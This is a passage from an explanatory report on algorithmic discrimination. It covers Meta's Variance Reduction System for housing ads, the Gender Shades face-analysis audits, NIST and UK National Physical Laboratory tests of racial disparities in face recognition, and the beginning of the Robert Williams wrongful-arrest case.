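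Meta also agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System. The system compares two racial breakdowns for each housing ad. One is the breakdown of all ad views in the past 30 days among people eligible to see the ad, and the other is the breakdown of the ad's own views. Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

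variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible share − delivered share|

Suppose Black users account for 20% of eligible views and 30% of an ad's actual views, white users account for 50% and 40%, and the other groups' shares match. The variance is ½ × (10 + 10), or 10%, so a tenth of the ad's views would have to move from Black users to white users for the actual shares to match the eligible ones.

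The system reduces variance by changing bids. In Meta's auctions, the ad with the highest total value wins:

total value = bid × estimated chance that the user acts + ad quality

In an invented example, a housing ad has a bid of 10 and a quality score of 0.10. Meta estimates a 3% chance of a click from a Black user and 2% from a white user, so the ad's total values are 0.40 and 0.30. Against a rival ad worth 0.35, it wins the auction only for the Black user. If the system multiplies the bid for the white user by 1.3, the total value for that user rises to 0.36 and the ad wins both auctions.

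The software that adjusts the bids receives a numerical summary of each user and the latest variance figures, but not the user's race. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* argues that if the system works, the result is the same as if it had used race directly.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* gave Meta until the end of 2023 to bring variance by race to 10% or less for 81% of housing ads. According to Imana and colleagues, the target covered ads with at least 1,000 views. The variance formula measures only who sees an ad, so it could not detect arrest ads that appeared more often beside Black-associated names.

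Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta pays, issued five compliance reports between June 2023 and October 2024. Guidehouse recalculates the variance from totals that Meta supplies, but it can do little to verify those totals because it runs no test ads and has no access to Meta's internal data.

### An outside test of Meta's system

In a 2025 evaluation, Imana and colleagues ran the same ads with and without the system, which they turned on by labelling ads for other products as housing ads. Variance by race was above 10% in all 18 comparisons without the system, but with it fell below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15 of them.

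That success is partly a result of how it was calculated. The researchers could not see the eligible shares, so they estimated them by averaging the results of the ads that ran with the system on. Those ads were bound to be fairly close to their own average. The test is good evidence that the system made the audiences for different ads more alike, but weaker evidence that those audiences matched the eligible audience.

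Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, where it reduced the skew much less. An ad for a hair product reached audiences that were 60% to 65% Black without the system and about 43% Black when labelled as a housing ad. When labelled as a job or credit ad, it reached audiences that were 55% to 60% Black. This comparison used only one ad, but the researchers repeated it on three audiences.

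On average, the system also reduced the number of people ads reached by 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching each person by 12%. In four of six tests with the hair product, both groups being compared saw the ad less often, so a smaller gap did not mean that either group gained. Dividing a $20 budget equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women worked better and usually reached more people in every group. However, this requires choosing viewers openly by race, and most advertisers don't have the data to do it.

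The settlement has other gaps. Its terms count views instead of people, so Meta could improve an ad's figures by showing it repeatedly to the same few users. They also give small and large ads equal weight. In a sample of political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all views, so Meta could in principle meet the 81% target by adjusting only the smaller ads, which would leave most views unchanged. The researchers do not show that it has done so.

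Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. It is unclear whether Meta has kept the system running since then.

### Disparate impact since 2025

The federal government is now less likely to bring such cases because President Trump signed an executive order in April 2025 telling agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. But an executive order cannot repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into federal employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act also allows such claims. Private plaintiffs can still sue under these laws, as well as under state and local ones.

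One such case concerns college ads, which the Meta settlement did not cover. In February 2025 the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights organisation, sued Meta in the District of Columbia, alleging that it steered ads for for-profit colleges towards Black users and ads for public colleges towards white users. The Lawyers' Committee's *New lawsuit challenges big tech firm Meta for discrimination* says the suit cites a 2024 academic study of paired college ads, evidently the one by Imana, Korolova and Heidemann. Brookings' *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* describes the suit as one of the few to focus solely on ad delivery, and as a model for using local law while the federal government retreats from civil rights enforcement.

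Meta asked the court to dismiss the case, relying partly on Section 230, a federal law that protects online platforms from liability for content that other people supply. In July 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court rejected that defence for now in her *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*. She reasoned that the alleged harm came from Meta's own steering of the ads, not from what the colleges wrote in them. She also found that the plaintiff had adequately alleged a disparate impact under the District's Human Rights Act.

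The judge had to accept the plaintiff's allegations as true at this stage, so she has not decided whether Meta's system discriminates. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Rights Center v. Meta Platforms, Inc* listed the case as ongoing in September 2025.

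## Gender Shades and the unequal errors of commercial face analysis

Face analysis software estimates characteristics such as sex or age from a photograph of a face. Face recognition software compares photographs of faces to identify a person. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested only face analysis, so its error rates do not measure how often a system mistakes one person for another.

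Joy Buolamwini began the research after noticing by chance that one company's program seemed to track some faces worse than others, according to MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin type bias in commercial artificial intelligence systems*. She and Timnit Gebru later tested products that had various functions, but every one labelled faces as male or female, which made errors easy to count. Unlike an auditor of COMPAS, they knew the correct labels in advance.

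### A more balanced test

Buolamwini and Gebru first looked at two standard sets of test photographs. People with lighter skin made up 79.6% of IJB-A, a US government set covering 500 public figures, and 86.2% of Adience, which covers about 2,200 people. Only 22 of the people in IJB-A were darker-skinned women, so a product could fail on most of them and still get a high score.

The researchers built their own dataset, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist decided each person's final skin type label using the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). The researchers counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. They used skin type instead of race because racial categories differ between countries and Black Americans have a wide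 range of skin tones. The results are therefore not error rates for Black and white Americans.

In April and May 2017 they tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a service of the Chinese company Megvii. The table shows the share of each group that each product misclassified:

| | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
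| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The study's best-known figures are error rates of 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Each is the highest rate any product had for that group, and the two come from different products. The largest gap between these groups within one product was IBM's, at 34.4 percentage points. MIT News reported that two of the products did barely better than guessing for women with the darkest skin type, with error rates of 46.5% and 46.8%.

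Face++ did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men, but much worse on darker-skinned women than on any other group. Comparing results by skin type or sex alone would have understated this disparity.

The overall figures hid it even more. IBM's overall error rate is the average of its four group rates, weighted by each group's share of the photographs:

0.213 × 34.7% + 0.250 × 12.0% + 0.233 × 7.1% + 0.303 × 0.3% = 12.1%

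IJB-A had far fewer darker-skinned women and far more lighter-skinned men. With its mix of people and the same four error rates, the calculation becomes:

0.044 × 34.7% + 0.160 × 12.0% + 0.202 × 7.1% + 0.594 × 0.3% = 5.1%

IBM could then have reported 95% accuracy for a product that misclassified a third of darker-skinned women.

### The follow-up audit

The three companies received the results in December 2017, before publication, and all released new versions within about seven months. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) tested the new versions on the same photographs in August 2018. It also tested Amazon's Rekognition and a product from a smaller company, Kairos.

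| | Everyone, 2017 | Everyone, 2018 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 6.6% | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 8.7% | not tested | 31.4% |

Amazon and Kairos made no errors on lighter-skinned men. Raji and Buolamwini attribute the other companies' progress to the pressure of being named publicly. The timing supports this, but nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so those two may also have been improving.

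The gains may also be narrower than they look. The companies did not have the test set, but *Gender Shades* described it well enough for them to rebuild it and tune their products to similar photographs. In a later audit, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) found that Amazon's and Microsoft's gaps were smallest on classifying sex, the task auditors had already tested.

### Amazon's objections

Amazon responded with *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, a post rejecting the findings by Matt Wood, an executive at its cloud computing division, AWS. Wood first objected that face analysis and face recognition use different technology and training data, so errors in one are a poor guide to errors in the other. The main public concern was police use of Rekognition, which involved face recognition.

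The audit measured how accurately Rekognition classified people's sex, so Amazon was right that it could not show how often the software matched the wrong person. But Amazon also sold the sex classification feature. Buolamwini replied that any system that analyses faces needs testing for bias, and that police can use a person's apparent sex to narrow a search. Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed* summarises her reply.

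Wood also objected that the researchers had not stated their confidence threshold. ITIF's *Note to Press* (2019), from a technology think tank, made the same criticism. Rekognition gives each answer a confidence score, and Amazon's documentation recommended ignoring answers that scored below 99% where a mistake could harm someone. The researchers had accepted whichever of the two labels scored higher.

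IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own copy of the test, compared with the auditors' 17.0%, because it counted only answers with at least 99% confidence. But a product that withholds uncertain answers has not classified those faces correctly. If it withholds more answers for darker-skinned women, the disparity remains in the form of missing answers instead of wrong ones. A fair comparison would report both the error rate and the share of faces left unclassified.

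A recommended threshold also helps only if customers use it. Buolamwini pointed out that people often keep the default settings. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, which used Rekognition for face recognition, told a reporter, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." It later said that it used the results only as leads and that officers made the decisions.

Amazon's remaining evidence came from its own tests. Wood said the auditors had used an outdated version, and that the new one, released in November 2018, showed no significant difference in accuracy across six ethnic groups, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women in each. The new version may well have been better, but the older one was current when the audit took place in August. Buolamwini also objected that Amazon had not described its test data well enough for anyone to judge the result. Amazon had sorted people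 by ethnicity, so even an accurate result could hide a higher error rate among people with the darkest skin.

Wood also reported no false matches when Amazon compared parliamentary photographs with a million others at the 99% threshold. This test did concern recognition, but he did not say how many true matches Rekognition missed at that strict threshold.

In spring 2019, 26 researchers publicly disputed Amazon's response and asked it to stop providing Rekognition to police. They included Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at Amazon's cloud division, according to Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition*.

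### Image quality, skin tone or something else

Poor photographs could have caused some of the errors. The European photographs tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the 437 South Africans, whose photographs were sharp and consistent. In this group, the three products misclassified 24% to 36% of the darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned women. About 27 lighter-skinned women are too few to show that the products never misclassify such women, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

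The follow-up audit is stronger evidence that image quality was not the main cause. Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women fell from 20.8% to 1.5% on the same photographs, so nearly all of those images contained enough information for a correct answer. Cameras that expose darker skin badly could still have made the task harder for the earlier software.

In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) tested whether skin tone itself caused the unequal errors. Most of them worked at IBM, and they ran IBM's product on a close copy of the parliamentary set. Its error rate for darker-skinned women was 17.5%, which supports the auditors' figure.

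They then changed only the skin tone in the photographs. The product had misclassified more than 30 of the 212 darker-skinned women. Lightening their skin by a simple method corrected 5 of these errors, and a more realistic method corrected 9. Darkening the skin of 296 lighter-skinned women produced no new errors with the simple method and 2 with the realistic one.

The researchers conclude that skin tone by itself has a minimal effect. This is fair for the lighter-skinned women but slightly too strong for the darker-skinned women, for whom the more realistic method corrected about a quarter of the errors. Skin tone still leaves most of the gap unexplained.

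Hair was another suspect, because most of the misclassified darker-skinned women had short hair. These are the shares of women whom IBM's product classified correctly:

| | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned women |
|---|---|---|
| Short hair | 75% | 90% |
| Long hair | 92% | 99.5% |

Errors were more common for women with short hair in both groups, and 72% of the darker-skinned women had short hair, compared with 46% of the lighter-skinned women. But there was still a gap between the two groups among women with hair of the same length. Muthukumar and colleagues also built classifiers that used only the face, with the hair cropped out. One correctly classified 66% of darker-skinned women and 80% of lighter-skinned women. A gap can therefore arise without information about hair, although IBM's product, which processed images that included hair, may still have relied on it.

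*Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020) used artificial faces to vary one feature at a time, which is hard to do with real photographs. Changing skin tone had no consistent effect on errors, while shorter hair led to more errors for women but not for men. The researchers tested their own classifiers rather than the commercial products, but their classifiers made similar errors on the parliamentary photographs.

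Muthukumar and colleagues suspect differences in the shape of the lips, eyes and cheeks. They also trained a simple classifier, which treated lip and eye makeup as strong signs that a face was female. This evidence is more tentative, because the classifier was less accurate than IBM's product and may have relied on different features.

None of this rules out unbalanced training data as a cause. If a product is trained mostly on photographs of lighter-skinned celebrities, and nearly all the women in them have long hair or wear makeup, it may misclassify women with neither, and more of those women may be darker-skinned. Buolamwini and Gebru had similarly suggested that darker skin might go with facial features or styles of appearance that were rare in the training photographs. Skin tone would then be a proxy for the actual cause of the errors, but the errors would still fall mostly on darker-skinned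 women.

The companies' training sets are secret, so outsiders can't check this directly. IBM and Microsoft implied that more varied data had helped them improve, but they may have changed their algorithms at the same time. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) cites a model that was trained on a racially balanced dataset and reached an average accuracy of 94.4%. That average doesn't show whether the gap closed because, like IBM's overall figure, it can hide differences between groups.

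### Restrictions and the move to age estimation

In June 2020, during nationwide protests for racial equality, IBM left the face recognition market. Amazon paused police use of its face recognition for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not let police use its product until Congress regulated the technology. Amazon's and Microsoft's restrictions applied to police use of face recognition, so they did not address errors in classifying sex.

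Face analysis has since increasingly been used to check age, as new laws require proof that customers are old enough to buy alcohol or use certain websites. NIST tests age-estimation algorithms on photographs from visa applications, immigration offices, border crossings and arrests. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best algorithm's average error on the same set of visa photographs fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 years in 2024.

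Average error does not show how often an algorithm mistakes a child for an adult. NIST therefore also tests a rule that accepts anyone who appears to be 25 or older and asks everyone else for further proof of age. A false positive is an underage person whom the rule accepts. The August 2025 update of NIST's report gives these false positive rates for 17-year-old girls:

| Algorithm | Born in East Africa | Born in Eastern Europe |
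|---|---|---|
| Cognitec | 8% | 0.6% |
| Innovatrics (newer version) | 17% | 2% |
| Dermalog (newer version) | 11% | 31% |

The direction of the disparity depends on the algorithm. An age check using either of the first two algorithms would protect East African girls less well, while one using the third would protect Eastern European girls less well. NIST uses region of birth as a proxy for ethnicity and does not try to measure skin tone. Hanaoka and colleagues argue that algorithms probably respond to many facial features besides skin tone, which is consistent with the experiments on classifying sex.

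Demographic disparities and average errors are falling among the newest age-estimation algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, which covers NIST's report of 15 May 2026. Innovatrics reduced its average error for East African men and women to below 3.5 years, and Cognitec reduced its error for East African women. Lower average errors don't establish that the gaps in false positives have closed. Singal (2026), in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends*, reports that the ranking of algorithms still changes with the demographic group, the image resolution and the age threshold.

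## False matches by race in government tests of face recognition

Face recognition, unlike the software that Gender Shades tested, can mistake one person for another. The best evidence on how its errors differ by race comes from government laboratories in the United States and Britain.

### How the software decides on a match

A neural network converts each photograph into a feature vector, a list of numbers meant to capture what distinguishes one face from another. Developers train the network to produce more similar lists for two photographs of the same person than for photographs of different people. The software calculates a similarity score from any two lists and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold, which operators usually set at the same value for everyone.

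In one-to-one matching, such as unlocking a phone or checking a passport, a false negative shuts out the rightful user, who can usually try again. A false positive lets someone else in, which harms the phone's owner or the border agency.

In one-to-many matching, a false negative is a missed lead, which may benefit the person in the photograph, while a false positive can put an innocent person under suspicion. That person is someone whose photograph is in the gallery when police search for an unknown suspect, and usually a passer-by when a camera scans a crowd for people on a watchlist.

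Some investigators search without a threshold. The software returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, perhaps 50, and a person looks through them. A search for someone who is not in the gallery always produces false candidates, whatever the race of the person being searched for.

### What NIST found in 2019

In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The FBI supplied mugshots, and the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security supplied photographs from visa applications, applications for immigration benefits and border crossings. Only the mugshots had race labels. For the other sets, the researchers used country of birth as a proxy and limited the analysis to 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration.

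False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. False negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3.

In the high-quality immigration application photographs, false positive rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. In the US mugshots, American Indians had the highest rates, and Black and Asian people also had raised rates. Women's rates were typically two to five times men's, and children and elderly people had higher rates than middle-aged adults. In one-to-many searches of 1.6 million mugshots, NIST found higher false positive rates for Black women.

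False negatives followed a different pattern. In the mugshots, Black people had the lowest rates and Asian people and American Indians the highest. Grother and colleagues caution that this may have nothing to do with race, because more time may have passed between the photographs of some groups, and ageing makes a person harder to match. In the lower-quality border photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had the highest rates. Poor lighting can hide the detail in a dark-skinned face, so better cameras should reduce this disparity. They would help less with false positives, which occur even in excellent photographs when the software gives two people's faces similar lists of numbers.

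Several algorithms developed in China reversed part of the pattern, with low false positive rates for East Asian faces, sometimes below those for white faces. This may be because Chinese developers train on more East Asian faces. NIST did not test causes, but Patrick Grother, the lead author, called the result "an encouraging sign" that more varied training data could help.

Balancing training photographs by race takes more than including equal numbers of faces from each group. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes a dataset with equal numbers of white, Indian, Asian and African faces. Researchers later found that the Asian and Indian faces consistently appeared larger in the pictures.

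### Why one threshold gives unequal error rates

If a network has learned few of the features that distinguish people within a group, photos of different people in that group will tend to get higher similarity scores. Even a small difference in scores can produce a large difference in false matches, because only the highest scores reach the threshold for a match.

Suppose the scores for pairs of strangers follow a bell curve in two groups. The threshold is 4.75 standard deviations above group A's average, which gives a false match rate of about 1 in a million. If group B's average is half a standard deviation higher, the same threshold is 4.25 standard deviations above it, and group B's rate is about 1 in 100,000. A difference of one standard deviation would make group B's rate almost 90 times group A's.

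In this example, raising the threshold would lower both rates but increase the ratio between them. A separate threshold for each group could equalise the rates, but the software would first have to classify everyone by race. Grother and colleagues considered thresholds tailored to each person and advised against them.

### How a large gallery multiplies false matches

A false match rate of 1 in 100,000 sounds negligible, but a search may involve 100,000 comparisons. If each comparison with a stranger has a probability f of producing a false match, the probability of at least one in a gallery of N strangers is

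P = 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

| Strangers in the gallery | f = 1 in a million | f = 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |

In the largest gallery, the second group's probability is only 1.6 times the first's, because no probability can exceed 100%. The second group still averages ten times as many false matches per search, 10 compared with 1.

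The formula assumes that every comparison has the same chance of error and that the comparisons are independent. Neither assumption is quite true, because some faces resemble many others. False matches therefore cluster in a few searches, and the share of searches with at least one false match is lower than the formula predicts.

Grother and colleagues cite a study for the Department of Homeland Security in which false matches were about 100 times as common between people of the same age, sex and race as between people paired at random. The risk of a false match in a search for a young Black woman therefore depends mainly on how many young Black women are in the gallery.

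Some search algorithms don't make N separate comparisons. NIST found several whose false positive rates barely changed with the size of the gallery. *FRTE Demographics*, NIST's current page on the subject, therefore says that the formula does not apply to such algorithms, which need their own tests.

### The industry's reading

The Security Industry Association, the trade association for security companies, drew a more favourable conclusion from the 2019 study. Its *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* stresses that the most accurate algorithms had "undetectable" differences between groups, and takes this as evidence that the technology is not inherently biased.

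NIST did use the word, but only for differences in false positives in one-to-many searches, and only for some developers' algorithms. It named six developers, including Idemia and NEC. Most of the algorithms it tested showed racial differences. A search algorithm has an advantage because it can use the rest of the gallery to correct for a photograph that gets high scores against many people. The association is right that large disparities are avoidable in searches, but a buyer still has to check the particular algorithm.

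The association also argues that large ratios can hide small absolute rates. In one example from the study, the false match rate was 0.1% for Black women, ten times the rate for white men. A rate of 0.1% may be acceptable for checking one passport. At the same threshold, comparing a Black woman's photo with photos of 100,000 other Black women would produce about 100 false matches, although an agency would normally set a stricter threshold for such searches.

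Its third argument concerns searches that return a fixed number of candidates. NIST called differences in false positives "immaterial" in such searches because each one returns the same number of faces, but the software still determines whose faces they are. In a British test described below, the gallery had equal numbers of men and women from three ethnic groups, and the searches were weighted to match. Even without a threshold, Black women made up 20% of the top false candidates and white men 13%.

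The association's strongest criticism is that some of the test data may be mislabelled. One of the most accurate algorithms had a false match rate of about 1% for people born in Somalia and 0.07% for people born in neighbouring Ethiopia, a gap that seems too large to be due to ethnicity. Wrong labels could explain it. If an agency files one person's photographs under two names, the test counts a correct match between them as an error.

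### NIST's figures since 2019

Face recognition has become much more accurate since that study. According to the Federation of American Scientists, error rates fell by a factor of three in NIST's one-to-one tests and by a factor of five in mugshot searches between 2020 and 2025. In March 2026 the best algorithm missed about 1 in 500 true matches between mugshots at a threshold that allowed one false match in a million comparisons.

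The ratios between groups are still large. NIST last updated its demographic tables for one-to-one algorithms on 5 March 2025. It sets one threshold for each algorithm, then measures false matches between people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. From these tables, the federation calculates average ratios for the ten best-performing algorithms:

| Comparison | Ratio of false positive rates |
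|---|---|
| West Africans to Eastern Europeans | about 23 |
| Women to men | about 4.6 |
| People over 65 to people aged 20 to 35 | about 2.9 |

Differences by origin, sex and age compound. The top algorithm's false match rate for West African women over 65 was 358 times its rate for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. It falsely matched roughly 1 in 50 pairs of the women and 1 in 15,000 pairs of the men. Better overall accuracy has therefore not removed the disparity in one-to-one matching. Some developers have narrowed the gap in successive versions, while others have widened it.

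The 358-fold figure is less reliable than the averages because it compares the two most extreme groups, and the narrower groups have less data. Wrong labels may also be more common in some countries than in others. Brendan Klare, the chief scientist of a leading face recognition company, told the federation that the racial difference in practice is about 1.5-fold. The federation gives no data to support his estimate.

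None of these tests used surveillance images, which may be blurred, badly lit or taken from above. Even a moderate drop in quality can cause many more errors. The best mugshot algorithm missed about 1 in 30 true matches, instead of 1 in 500, when it compared kiosk photographs with visa photographs. The federation thinks that racial differences may also grow as the task gets harder, but the evidence is limited because nobody has a large collection of surveillance images with reliable names and demographic labels.

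### The UK Police National Database

Police throughout the UK can use face recognition software to search the Police National Database's roughly 19 million custody photographs, which are taken when people are detained at a police station. They run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, to test the software, which was version 5.5 of a Cognitec product.

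National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports searches for 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, in a gallery of about 180,000 custody photographs. When the right person was in the gallery and there was no threshold, the software ranked that person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. NPL then ran 3,914 searches with the right person left out, so that any match was false. The columns for each group show the share of these searches that produced a false match:

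| Threshold | White | Asian | Black | Black women | Black men | True matches found, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 91.9% |
| 0.85 | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0% | 97.4% |
| 0.80 | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 99.0% |
| 0.75 | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 99.5% |
| 0.70 | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 99.8% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false-match rate for Black volunteers was more than 100 times the rate for white volunteers, but that ratio is very imprecise because apparently only one white volunteer had a false match. At 0.70, every group had many more errors, and the ratio was about 4. The 9.9% rate for Black women comes from only 60 volunteers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 15%. Black men's rate at 0.80 was far lower, and below the 5.3% for Asian men, so an average for all Black people hides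 most of these differences.

The strictest threshold, 0.90, removed the disparity in false matches but created one in missed matches. At that threshold, the software found 87% of the Black volunteers in the gallery, 91% of the white volunteers and 98% of the Asian volunteers.

The Home Office said the software was more likely to return wrong matches for some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". It did not publish the threshold police use, but said that at that threshold the software found the right person over 99% of the time. In NPL's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the racial disparity was large.

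Police chiefs had known about the problem and acted on it for a short time. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that forces successfully lobbied against a higher match threshold because it gave them fewer potential suspects. According to Briefly's summary of the investigation, which has the same title, the National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold and reversed the decision a month later. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches with a potential match from 56% to 14%.

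In NPL's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only 7% of the true matches, but the police lost three-quarters of their potential matches. Some of those must have been false, but such a large drop suggests that real search photographs, which often come from CCTV and phones, get much lower scores than NPL's clear portraits even when the match is correct. The higher threshold may therefore cause the police to miss many genuine leads.

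A false match puts someone in the database at risk, usually someone of the same race as the person police are looking for. The racial mix of police searches therefore affects who is falsely matched, as does the software. NPL recalculated its results as if the searches had the same ethnic mix as arrests. Black women account for about 1% of arrests but made up 9% of the top false candidates at a threshold of 0.70. White men account for 69% of arrests and made up 29% of the false candidates. These figures probably overstate the disparity in the real database, because NPL's gallery had as many Black women as white men.

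### The replacement algorithm

Version 5.5 of Cognitec's software was out of date when NPL tested it. The company says later versions have much less bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office instead bought an algorithm from Idemia, one of the developers NIST had singled out in 2019.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a test with the same volunteers and almost the same gallery. The lowest score for a true match was 3,981 and the highest for a false one was 3,051, so any threshold between them gave no errors for any group. This result also makes wrong labels an unlikely explanation for Cognitec's disparity, because Idemia's software would probably have given high scores to any photographs of the volunteers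 that were in the gallery under other names.

To compare the two products when both make errors, it helps to choose thresholds at which their overall false positive rates are similar:

| | Everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitec, threshold 0.80 | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| Idemia, threshold 2,212 | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 3.8% |

The racial differences in Idemia's false positives were not statistically significant at this or any other threshold NPL tested. At a very strict threshold, however, the system missed a larger share of Black volunteers (7.5%) than of white (4.8%) or Asian volunteers (2.6%).

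A perfect score in a test with 401 people and clear photographs may not hold in police use. The real database is about 100 times as large as the test gallery, and NPL notes that police may need to adjust the threshold for poorer images. If they lower it to find leads they would otherwise miss, false matches could return.

The Home Office planned to begin operational testing of the new algorithm in early 2026 and asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces were using face searches. In November 2026 the inspectorate reported that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). The inspectorate also found that some users had searched with blurred photographs, which NPL had excluded from its tests. Earlier that month the government had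 announced new laws and an independent watchdog for police face recognition (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026).

### Live recognition in British streets

As of March 2026, 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales also used live face recognition, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. Cameras scan passers-by and alert officers to anyone who seems to match a watchlist. Watchlists are far smaller than the national database, so each passer-by is much less likely to be falsely matched, but a camera may scan tens of thousands of people in a day.

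The choice of threshold also mattered in NPL's 2023 test of the NEC software used by the Metropolitan and South Wales police forces. Some settings produced no statistically significant racial difference. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports that significantly more Black volunteers had false matches at lower thresholds.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested another product on video of the volunteers walking through crowds in London and Cardiff. At a threshold of 55, which some forces have used, the racial difference in false alerts was not significant. But there were only seven false alerts, all for three people: a Black woman, a Black man and an Asian man. With so few errors, the test could have detected only a very large difference. At a threshold of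 50, there were 21 false alerts and the difference was significant, with rates of 1.7% for Black volunteers and zero for white ones.

NPL obtained those rates with a watchlist of 180,000 faces, much larger than any in use. When false matches are rare, their rate is roughly proportional to the size of the watchlist, so NPL divided the rates by 10 to estimate the results for 18,000 faces. By this estimate, about 1 in 375 Black women walking past would trigger a false alert at a threshold of 50. Police guidance suggests a limit of 1 in 1,000, so NPL judged this setting inequitable. With a watchlist of 1,800 faces, the estimated rate for the same software and threshold falls to about 1 in 3,700, which is within the limit.

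## How false face matches have led to wrongful arrests

A false face match harms someone only when people act on it. The best-documented US example is the arrest of Robert Williams, a Black man from a suburb of Detroit, in January 2020. It was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest to follow a false face match, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*. His lawsuit led to the release of testimony and police records that show each step leading to the arrest.

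### From the store video to a candidate list

On 2 October 2018 a man stole five watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. A security camera filmed him from above in poor light, and a baseball cap shaded his face. Detroit police did nothing for five months, according to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which sets out Williams's allegations. In March 2019 a detective asked for a face search, and the department sent three stills to the Michigan State Police.

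King (2023), in *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King*, reconstructed the search for Williams's lawyers. The state police examiner chose one still and cropped it. King estimates that the thief's eyes were only 17 to 20 pixels apart. Vendors had told him that some software can work with about 35 pixels if the picture is otherwise nearly ideal.

The search system ran algorithms from two companies, Rank One and NEC, on about 49 million photographs, including driving-licence, arrest and prison photographs. Each algorithm was set to return either 243 faces or none, and both returned 243. Rank One's algorithm ranked Williams ninth, based on the photograph from an expired licence, and NEC's list did not include him. His current licence photograph was also in the database, but neither algorithm returned it. A search of the FBI's database returned no one.

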